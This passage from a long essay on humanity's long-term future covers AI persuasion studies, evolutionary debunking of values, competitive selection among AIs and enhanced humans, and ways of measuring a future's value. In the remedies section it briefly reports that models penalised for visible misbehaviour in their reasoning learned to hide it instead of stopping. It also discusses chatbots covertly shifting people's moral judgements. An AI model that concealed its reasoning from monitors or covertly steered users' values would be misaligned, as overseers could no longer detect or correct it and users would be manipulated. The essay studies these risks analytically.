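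The weights from the worked example show how well the second method can pay. Suppose the world gives people 40% of what they hope for in relationships, 60% in pleasure and 90% in knowledge. By the humans' original weights, their overall satisfaction is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.56.

By their final weights, the AI's score has risen by about 35%, to about 0.76, even though nobody has made a friend or saved a marriage.

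Häggström's argument that an intelligent AI would protect its final goal does not rule this out, because the goal of giving people what they want stays the same while their wants change. A later inspection might find nothing wrong, because people would sincerely report that they had what they wanted. Unlike engineered contentment, this can happen without anyone intending it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI's actions influence the values by which people will later judge it. For example, everyday contact with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let AIs act on their own.

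Telling the AI to serve the values that people held on some fixed date would preserve those people's mistakes, and they would have had no considered views on technologies that did not exist yet. Developers could avoid this difficulty by asking what people would want if no AI had ever influenced them, but that question may have no sensible answer in a society that AIs have helped to run for a century. A ban on lying to people, addicting them or traumatising them would exclude the crudest ways of changing their values. The AI would still have many other ways to do so, since every upbringing shapes a child's values somehow. Most people also want their descendants to be free to change their minds, and a rule strict enough to stop AIs from steering human values might stop humans from improving them.

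### How far AI systems already change people's minds

No AI can yet rewrite a person's values, but a short conversation with one can have a measurable effect. The largest experiments concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, which tested how well 19 language models could persuade a total of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points further than a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o remained a month later.

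The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, so errors could easily spread along with agreement.

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for stricter judgement, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later.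 Ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they had not noticed the attempt to influence them. The study was small, and the result for stricter judgement came from only 26 people. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings might have drifted anyway, although the researchers report that further analysis ruled this out.

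An AI can have some effect on people without taking sides. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner likes the current city. For one dilemma, 150 of them first had a discussion with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary.

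Rahman and colleagues found that right after talking to an AI, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, mainly because they rated achievement and power more highly. Compared with the control group, they had shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that participants' rankings of their values had become more similar.

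In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the effect may not last.

These results show that AIs can influence people, but not that people's deeper values would follow an AI's indefinitely. The longest follow-up lasted a month, and some effects faded within the hour. Nobody has measured an equivalent of the 30% in the worked example. The nearest figure comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad and changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI disagreed. But people probably give up an opinion about a stranger's face more easily than their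 love of their friends.

### Evolutionary debunking

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give a reason to distrust agreement that comes from a shared origin, even though it seems more innocent than agreement that comes from influence because nobody has been manipulated. Many technical proposals assume that AIs should do what humans prefer. Dale and Saad object that some humans are sadists, and that humanity's moral record is bad enough that an AI following human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They then ask where human preferences came from.

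According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so the fact that we hold them is no evidence that they are right. For comparison, suppose you discover that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

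Some versions of the argument target all moral values, others only a few. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone. Dale and Saad consider the sweeping versions the least plausible and do not claim that any version succeeds. They argue that developers have to deal with these arguments because a capable AI will come across them and may change its values in response.

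If a debunking argument succeeds, it also weakens agreement that rests on a shared human origin. Suppose AIs and enhanced humans all believe that parents should put their own children first. The humans inherited the belief and the AIs learned it from human writing, so in both cases it comes from evolution. In terms of the earlier calculation, the AI is copying a judge who may do no better than a coin toss. But human writing also contains centuries of criticism of our instincts, and an AI that had learned from this criticism might be a better judge than the evolutionary origin of its beliefs would suggest.

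Anti-realists can reply that evolution could not have led us away from independent moral truths, because there are none. Table manners, for example, are not mistaken just because they have a history. But Dale and Saad show that this defence is incomplete. Suppose a man thinks that what is right depends on what people would accept after fully informed reflection, and he also believes that wasting food is always wrong. If he would drop that belief on learning why humans evolved to hold it, then it is false by his own theory.

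*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, goes further by proposing that AI developers define "human values" as the moral intuitions and other preferences that people share because they evolved together. On that definition, developers should want values with a shared origin. A commenter objects that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and loyalty to their own tribe, so what humans value is not necessarily good. The proposal may still suit someone who judges the future by values that are widely shared today, but it gives no independent evidence that those values are right.

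Debunking could even lead AIs and enhanced humans to the same wrong conclusion. An AI might rightly give up a prejudice against other species because it grew out of tribalism, then wrongly give up the belief that friends and family are important because it has similar roots. If enhanced humans found the same reasoning convincing, both sides would agree that relationships matter little, much as in the worked example. Dale and Saad therefore think AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little, since an unjustified change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a justified one would not make a dangerous AI safe.

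### When convergence should reassure

People who find convergence reassuring can point out that many of us would take it as a bad sign if AIs and enhanced humans reflected for centuries and still disagreed about what was worth having. Anyone who would become less confident on learning that they disagreed must become at least a little more confident on learning that they agree, because her present confidence is a weighted average of what it would be in each case.

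Agreement between AIs and enhanced humans may be only weak evidence that a future is good. Suppose someone thinks a good future and a bad one are equally likely, and that AIs and enhanced humans would agree in 60% of good futures and 50% of bad ones. Learning that they agree should raise this person's confidence in a good future from 50% to only 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or about 55%. If AIs could talk anyone into anything, agreement might be equally common in good and bad futures, in which case it should not change the person's confidence at all.

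Influence can also be a good way to learn. Pupils come to agree with their mathematics teacher because the teacher knows more mathematics. We can check whether influence is teaching people something by seeing whether it works equally well in either direction, since a teacher would struggle to convince the class that seven is even. By contrast, AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned voters to chatbots that promoted opposing candidates. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one voter in ten in Canada and Poland switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, which is not evidence that the candidate deserved to win.

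A better reply is that people could make some of the agreement independent. Developers could train AIs on different material, and some enhanced humans could reflect without AI advice before everyone compared conclusions. Dale and Saad suggest something similar for decisions: a "parliament" of diverse AIs that may act only when most or all of its members agree. If the members reason separately, a single bad argument is less likely to persuade them all. As a test, researchers might offer the parliament a slightly larger budget in return for killing someone who, unknown to its members, does not exist. If the rules required consensus, one vote against would be enough to reject the offer.

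Their illustration uses three copies of GPT-4, which developers would fine-tune to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The copies would have learned nearly everything from the same material, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than their different outlooks suggest. A group of separately trained AIs would be better, and so would adding a few members who were not AIs.

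Suppose AIs with very different training concluded that relationships deserved less weight than most people give them. Suppose enhanced humans who still loved their families independently reached the same conclusion, and ordinary people accepted it after hearing both sides. A woman who still weighted relationships at 0.5 would then have a serious reason to reconsider. She would have much less reason if the only people who agreed with the AIs had been asking them for advice for decades.

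## What competition would do to the things people value

A population's values can change even if nobody in it changes their mind or wants the shift to happen. Suppose that 99% of the settlers on a new planet keep one day a week free for music and family, while the other 1% work every day. The first group grows by 2% a year and the second by 3%. After about 471 years the two groups are equally large, and after 942 years the people who work every day make up 99% of the population. This calculation assumes that children keep their parents' habits and that the gap in growth lasts for centuries.

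### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, and compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied. It leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

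Farming is Assadi's main historical example. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had more people when the two groups fought over it. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably have voted against the change if they could have.

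Rich societies keep many practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, but Assadi gives two reasons why they may be able to do so only temporarily. First, people today have far more than they need to survive, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology has changed so fast that no set of institutions has had time to displace its rivals before conditions changed again. If progress slows, the more competitive institutions may have enough time.

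Selection can also change a trait that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In one market, every answer earned the same fee, right or wrong, but agents paid for each token (a fragment of text) they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that had altered versions of a successful agent's instructions.

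Over ten runs of this market, average accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less spent less but made more mistakes. In another market, with fines for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. The agents never learned the rules or how well they had done, so they cannot have decided to be careless. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which accuracy was known to depend on how much an agent wrote. Real customers would soon stop paying for wrong answers, but they punish only the losses that they notice and care about.

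Digital minds could evolve much faster than farming communities did if they were easy to copy and modify. Assadi suggests that they might become more focused and committed to their work, and might come to enjoy it more or be more afraid of doing it badly. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which they are no longer conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. Minds that had evolved to love their work might sincerely approve of their world even if it were bad by our standards.

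Assadi thinks that humanity needs at least one of three things to avoid such a future. A world government could ban practices that help in competition but that people do not want. Strong coordination among independent states could achieve the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could while farmers had no ships able to reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least

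P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others).

Someone who put these at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept a probability of at least 21%. A 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would lower this to about 19%. Assadi does not defend particular numbers, but anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

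### Whether good values can compete

In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith expects biological humans to become uncompetitive at almost all work in the long run. Their values could still compete if AIs worked on their behalf and brought back resources for people to spend on whatever they loved. He finds this picture strange in many ways, but he uses it to ask whether good values could lose even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

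Some competition leaves everybody worse off by their own standards. Two countries that build ever larger arsenals out of fear of each other would both rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. Several civilisations might waste much of the universe in a race to settle it, though all of them would prefer to go slower. An enforceable agreement would help everyone in these cases, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier. But agreements do not help if one competitor is happy with the outcome and has values that are better suited to winning.

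Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think that good values have no such handicap. The assumption is that a group of humans could gain long-term influence by any method available to an AI with bad values and similar resources. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both want energy, factories and allies, and would differ only in what they finally did with them. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and such an AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and copying its methods. By symmetry, all 100 competitors should expect equal shares, so humans should expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future.

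Christiano treats this as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build AIs that share their values, in which case they can't copy a strategy that relies on building powerful AIs. Humans are also fragile, so an AI could threaten them with a plague, and they could not make the same threat in return. Carlsmith adds that good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may stop to consider whether their strategy causes suffering while a less reflective rival goes ahead.

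### Locusts

The hardest case in Carlsmith's talk is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. A paperclip maximiser would not copy the locusts, because it would have nothing left to make paperclips from. People who wanted the galaxy for concerts and children would have to give those up to copy the locusts. The locusts would also refuse any treaty to limit the burning, because they value consumption itself.

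Carlsmith admits that he chose this example to break the assumption, and real competition might never produce a pure locust. But people who come to value money or territory for its own sake may gain an advantage over those who want it only as a means, so selection could gradually move values toward those of the locusts, even if nobody designs one.

A locust world might still contain some things of value. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and outwit each other, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and consciousness may come with any intelligence that can reflect on itself. Carlsmith is more doubtful about beauty and love. He suggests that people might feel about such a world much as they do about wild nature, which some see as a mix of good and bad and others find hard to be glad about at all.

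How much locusts could take depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, a commenter put the chance that defence has it at about 80%. If it does, whoever reached a galaxy first could hold it with few resources against attackers who had to send their forces an enormous distance. On this estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This figure is rough because it assumes that everything would be lost if attack has the advantage and nothing if defence does.

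*War in space*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a physical obstacle for attackers. Someone firing a laser from Andromeda at the Milky Way would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict a star's position well enough to hit it, but a habitat that kept changing course even slightly could be anywhere in a vast region by then.

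Defence would not solve everything. Commenters on the talk pointed out that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge attacks, and that a race to launch the first probes would reward whoever spent the least time thinking. A strong defence would also protect bad societies. If the rulers of a distant star system began torturing its inhabitants, nobody could get there to stop them.

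### Whether competition could produce good values

A more hopeful view starts from the fact that humans evolved under harsh competition for food and mates, yet love their friends, comfort strangers and write music. Anyone who thinks competition destroys everything except the urge to multiply has to explain how these traits evolved.

Competition does not always leave a single winner. Thousands of species of plankton live in the sea, even though they compete for the same light and nutrients in fairly uniform water. Frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common, can preserve variety. In Lake Tanganyika, one species of fish feeds by biting scales off other fish. Some have mouths that bend to the left and others to the right, so the two kinds attack from different sides. When one kind becomes common, prey watch the side it attacks from more closely, and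 the rarer kind gets more to eat.

AIs might keep each other in check in a similar way. If most negotiated in the same style, others would profit by learning to exploit it. An AI stronger than any one rival could still be weaker than all of them together, and they would have good reason to unite against a locust.

Cooperation also helps groups compete. People who trust each other can defeat a larger group of people who don't, so kindness, loyalty and a sense of fairness may have spread partly because they held groups together. AI societies with similar problems might develop similar values, much as birds and bats evolved wings independently. Language models have a head start because they have learned about these values from human writing.

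However, human values evolved in creatures that could not read each other's minds or work out the consequences of every betrayal. A rule against stealing saves people from having to calculate whether each theft would benefit them. AIs might not need the rule if they could do that calculation, or need trust if they could inspect each other's thoughts.

Even if AIs cooperate with each other, they may leave humans out. People are very good at working together, but this has done little for chickens, which can't bargain or retaliate. Humans might be in a similar position among much more powerful AIs. Companies already cooperate by keeping promises and protecting their reputations, yet few people care about a company for its own sake.

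The hopeful argument is also about how AIs would behave, but people care about motives too. Suppose a colleague visits you in hospital every week because she needs your vote for a promotion, and the visits stop the day after the vote. She wasn't your friend, even though she did what a friend would have done. An AI that was kind only while kindness was useful to it would be like her. Similarly, it could explore whenever exploring was useful without ever being curious. Humans did evolve affection that can outlast its usefulness, perhaps because no creature ever evolved that could always tell when affection had stopped being useful.

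Our history is good evidence that competition can produce things we value, but much weaker evidence that it would preserve them among minds that can copy, merge and redesign themselves. Relaxing the competition would not be enough to preserve them either, because values can also drift when nothing keeps them stable.

### Selection among AIs

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people who fear ambitious AIs are wrongly comparing them with animals. An animal must keep finding food and repairing its body. Animals that failed to do so left no descendants, so the survivors have a drive to look after themselves and outdo their rivals. A language model does nothing to secure its own electricity. People keep the models they find useful, which tends to produce models that please their users. Heylighen therefore worries less about AIs dominating people than about chatbots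 that reinforce the beliefs of deluded or desperate people.

This may explain why a chatbot has no ambition, but selection still changed the arithmetic agents, which had none either. It also matters who decides which AIs survive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when selection would favour AIs that help people. Helping uses resources that an AI could have used to copy itself. But copies of the same AI share software and hardware, so they can all fail together, and people may then choose to restore the AIs that have been helpful.

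A simplified example shows how selection can favour a mix of helpful and selfish behaviour. Suppose normal years alternate with years in which a shared failure strikes. Copies of an AI that help people stay constant in number, because people always restore them. Selfish copies triple in a normal year, but a failure wipes them out. A lineage that is always selfish dies at the first failure, and one that always helps never grows. If each copy has a 75% chance of helping each year and is otherwise selfish, the lineage grows by half in a normal year (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5) and shrinks to 75% of its size in a failure year. Over two years it grows by 12.5%. Selection therefore favours the mostly helpful lineage, although no AI in it needs to care about people.

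Helpful copies lose their advantage if people restore selfish ones too, or if AIs learn to restore themselves. There could also come to be too many AIs for people to restore. Checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit when others do, so fewer and fewer people may do it. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favour some helpfulness but not enough to stop the human population from shrinking. Heylighen's reassurance is most convincing while people still control which AIs get copied and repaired.

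### What competition would ask of enhanced humans

Competition would favour some enhancements much more than others. Employers and armies would pay for enhancements that improved concentration, memory and stamina or reduced the need for sleep. They would have little reason to pay for the musical ear that Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old posthuman having. Assadi expects selection to produce digital minds that are focused and committed to work, and many employers would want the same traits in people.

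Suppose two lawyers want the same promotion, which each of them values at 10 points. Without enhancement each has an even chance of getting it, which is worth 5. A treatment would let its user work through evenings and weekends, at a cost of 3 points in lost time with friends and children. If only one lawyer takes it, that lawyer is certain to win. One lawyer's expected scores are:

| Her choice | Her rival declines | Her rival takes it |
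|---|---|---|
| Decline | 5 | 0 |
| Take the treatment | 7 | 2 |

She does better by taking the treatment whatever her rival does, and the same is true for him, so both take it and end up with 2 instead of 5. Like the countries with their arsenals, they would both gain from an enforceable agreement, perhaps a law limiting working hours.

Suppose the treatment also removes the wish for free evenings. The lawyers no longer feel any loss, so each scores the result at 5, and neither has a reason to support the law. Competition first made them worse off by their own standards, then changed those standards. Colleagues who still want their evenings must compete with people who mainly want to get ahead.

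Rest, play and attachment have lasted partly because they are useful. Tired people make mistakes, children learn through play, and babies need someone devoted to them. Enhancement could remove that usefulness and leave only the time and effort they take. If a drug removed the effects of fatigue, a night's sleep would be eight lost hours, and if machines could raise children as well as parents do, an ambitious parent might come to see bedtime stories as lost time too.

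Which values competition favors depends largely on what people are competing for. A mother who leaves work early to see her daughter is at a disadvantage when competing for jobs. But people who badly want children do well if the competition is to leave the most descendants, which is one reason Hanson expects the Amish to make up so much of the future population.

Riis and colleagues found that people are reluctant to change traits they see as fundamental to who they are, and this reluctance would slow the changes that competition drives. Parents might give in more easily when choosing for a child who would have to compete with enhanced classmates, and the child could not refuse.

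If AIs eventually do nearly all the work, the pressure on people to compete could ease, because even the most enhanced lawyer would lose to a machine. People who owned enough of the machines could rest, play and raise families as they liked. Those who owned nothing would be much worse off, and the pressure might return for everyone if population growth used up the surplus the machines produced.

### Remedies and the danger of too much control

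Carlsmith considers banning the creation of agents with locust-like values to stop those values from winning, along with limiting reproduction, military build-up, technological progress and the settlement of space. These restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for a very long time. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will support life.

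A government with that much power could easily become a tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. There would be no freer country that might give its rulers doubts, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They might also make their own values permanent. This reminds Carlsmith of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A government that feared competition enough could treat any new religion or way of life as a threat.

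Agreements among equals carry less risk of tyranny but are harder to enforce. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. They monitored the system themselves and needed no outside authority.

Rival states may find it much harder to check each other's AIs. Some researchers have suggested that the states could jointly build robots to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust the software. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write innocent-looking code that would sabotage the inspection of nuclear warheads. The winner's program could accept as a warhead an object containing very little fissile material.

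Harsh control of AIs can also backfire. Lo and Zhao show that when people cannot judge AIs accurately, strong penalties may favour AIs that only appear helpful or that evade control. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Good behaviour that depends on restrictions may fade once the restrictions end, so people would need to keep rewarding helpful AIs.

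Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need to restrain competition a good deal, at least competition from locust-like values. When an audience member said this sounded much like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he largely agreed.

Specific limits on competition are less dangerous than a general power to suppress it, but people may have to adopt them early. Lawyers who still want their evenings free can vote for a law that protects that time, but once everyone has taken the treatment, there may be nobody left who wants the law.

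## How good the future has to be, and what compromise can secure

Suppose people restrain competition in time, no AI seizes control, and everyone becomes extremely rich. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world many of us would then hope for, which they call "common-sense utopia". In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, living wherever they choose, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that harms nobody else, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

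Most people alive today would probably accept this future if offered it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it might contain only a small fraction of the achievable value.

### What happy people might miss

Their case begins with mistakes that contented people could make without noticing. Common-sense utopia might be far too small, since a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system if value grows with the number of good lives. Its citizens might own artificial minds as people now own software, and give them lives that are painless but much worse than they could have been. If those minds could vote, they might multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. The citizens might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational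 drugs.

Many people already believe they are living through a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the extinction of species, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children killed by easily preventable diseases. If any of them is right, many decent people are untroubled by a moral catastrophe happening around them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that common-sense utopia looks close to ideal because it is just about within reach. A man may think a garden would make his life almost perfect, then get one and start wanting a workshop. People who reached common-sense utopia might likewise discover how much better things could be. This is a fair warning about the limits of our imagination, but the man's new wish doesn't show that the workshop matters as much as the garden did.

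### Measuring a future by a gamble

We need a scale to say that a future has lost "most" of its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged by a well-informed observer. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

They set the value of a best feasible future at 1 and the value of extinction, with no worthwhile successor, at 0. The value of any other future *F* is the probability *p* at which a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a gamble between those two:

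*v*(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If common-sense utopia is worth 0.4, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people would find that absurd. One explanation is that common-sense utopia is worth much more than 0.4. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) offers another in a note to the full series, which is that we can hope for a gamble without thinking it right to choose it. Someone might think the coin toss has more value and still believe that nobody may risk everyone else's life on it. To find out how they value the two prospects, we should ask which they would hope for if nobody could control the outcome.

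This scale can't represent every moral view, because it requires that any two prospects be comparable. Someone who thinks there is no answer to whether a world of monks is better than a world of explorers can't give such a number.

### Multiplying and averaging

Why would most futures score badly? MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is

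(½)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03,

and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. To reach half of that, a future must score at least 0.24. The probability that the product of five such factors exceeds a value *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

For *x* = 0.24 this gives about 1.5%. A future that scored 0.76 on every factor would qualify, but one that scored 0.2 on a single factor would fail even if the other four were perfect.

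The result changes completely if value is the average of the same five factors:

| | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Value at the 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures reaching half of that | 1.5% | 69% |

The shares fall to about 0.6% and 62% at the 99.99th percentile, which is the one used to define a best feasible future. The model's pessimistic result therefore comes almost entirely from multiplying.

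Multiplication is right when each factor is worthless without the others. Total wellbeing is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of lives with no wellbeing has a total of zero. For a hedonist, consciousness is another such factor. But friendship and music seem different, because we can regret the absence of music from a world without thinking that its close friendships are worthless.

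MacAskill and Moorhouse support their model with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They say that this person's wellbeing may be much closer to the level of an ordinary life than to that of an exceptionally good one. This is plausible, and it shows that one serious problem can spoil the enjoyment of many good things. However, most people with chronic back pain and a loving family have lives worth much more than nothing, so the example supports a model between an average and a product.

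The factors may not be independent either. A society wise enough to treat artificial minds well would probably handle other hard questions well. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the product reaches half of its 99.9th percentile in about 13% of futures instead of 1.5%, which is more than eight times as many but still a minority.

Another simplification makes the model too optimistic. None of its factors can be negative, so no future in the model can be worse than extinction, although a civilisation that spread torture through the galaxy surely would be.

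### Fussy and easygoing views

A moral view is "fussy" if it counts very few of the likely futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. MacAskill and Moorhouse class a view as fussy if, by its standards, a mostly-great future has less than about a 1% chance, assuming that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best.

If value grows in proportion to resources, a future has to use most of the resources within reach to come close to the best possible. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the others empty would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. How people use each galaxy probably matters greatly too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. He was probably exaggerating,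 but if the best experiences are many times better than good ones, a civilisation that settled for good ones would miss most of the value its resources could produce.

An easygoing view can avoid this by putting an upper limit on value, so that extra galaxies hardly matter once things are going well, but the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes and be fairly low. If it applied to the whole universe, including any distant aliens, humanity's contribution would be a tiny step along a very long curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough step, so value would still grow almost in proportion to our resources.

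Even then, much depends on how the view counts good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good in the future and *b* the amount of bad, both measured in solar systems' worth, and suppose value follows the curve *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). One solar system of common-sense utopia then scores *f*(1) = 0.5, just enough to count as mostly great. Now imagine people settle all 10²² stars within reach, and everything goes superbly except around one star, where things are as bad as they are good around any other.

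If we count good and bad separately, the value is *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*), which is almost exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With two bad stars, it falls to about 0.33. So a few bad stars among ten thousand billion billion are enough to stop this future from being mostly great. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, the value is *f*(*g* − *b*), which stays close to 1 even with a few bad stars.

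The joint method is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence of its own. A future with a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding one solar system of common-sense utopia would make that whole future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this hard to believe, and conclude that the easygoing views are few and not very plausible.

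Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign to a future. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, an unbounded view gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded views each give it 0.8. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view. On that assumption, astronomers who learned in the 1920s that the universe was a billion times larger than they had thought should have given the unbounded view a billionth of its former weight in ordinary decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that is absurd, and the methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence when people choose between good futures.

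### The case for good enough

Someone who asks whether the future will be good by human standards may not care how it compares with the best possible use of 20 billion galaxies. For example, a grandmother whose family is healthy and close does not think her life has gone badly just because a billion times more happiness was physically possible.

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The philosopher Michael Slote later argued that this can be reasonable even when a better option is available. A person who has had a good lunch may turn down a free snack that she would enjoy, because she is fine as she is. Similarly, people in common-sense utopia might decline to fill the galaxies because they already have enough.

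The usual objection to satisficing is that it lets people choose something worse for no reason. If someone could relieve a stranger's headache by pressing a button, without any downside, the fact that the stranger's life is already good enough would be a poor excuse for not pressing it. The objection is strongest when somebody else would benefit, as artificial minds would if their owners could easily give them richer lives. It is weaker against people who see no duty to create extra happy beings. A future can still be good when better ones are possible, and calling it good does not commit us to refusing improvements.

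MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see nothing special about reaching 50% of the best feasible value, since going from 10% to 20% adds as much as going from 45% to 55%. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session in April 2026, Moorhouse acknowledged a "missing mood" in how they measure value. Describing a future as having a tiny fraction of the best feasible value can make it sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could be much greater than everything humanity has enjoyed so far.

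The choice of scale still affects what people should work on today. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and the future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value, while making the future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. On these figures, improving the future could add 36 times as much value as ensuring survival. But for someone who thinks the default future would be worth 80%, each would add 16%, so they would not have this reason to look beyond survival.

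Gerald Gaus made a different criticism of ideals in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He compared possible societies to a landscape whose height represents justice. We know the nearby ground fairly well, because those societies resemble our own, but we know distant peaks poorly. Sometimes climbing the nearest hill takes us away from what we believe is the highest peak. People devoted to an ideal must then give up fairly certain improvements to pursue a society that may not be the most just.

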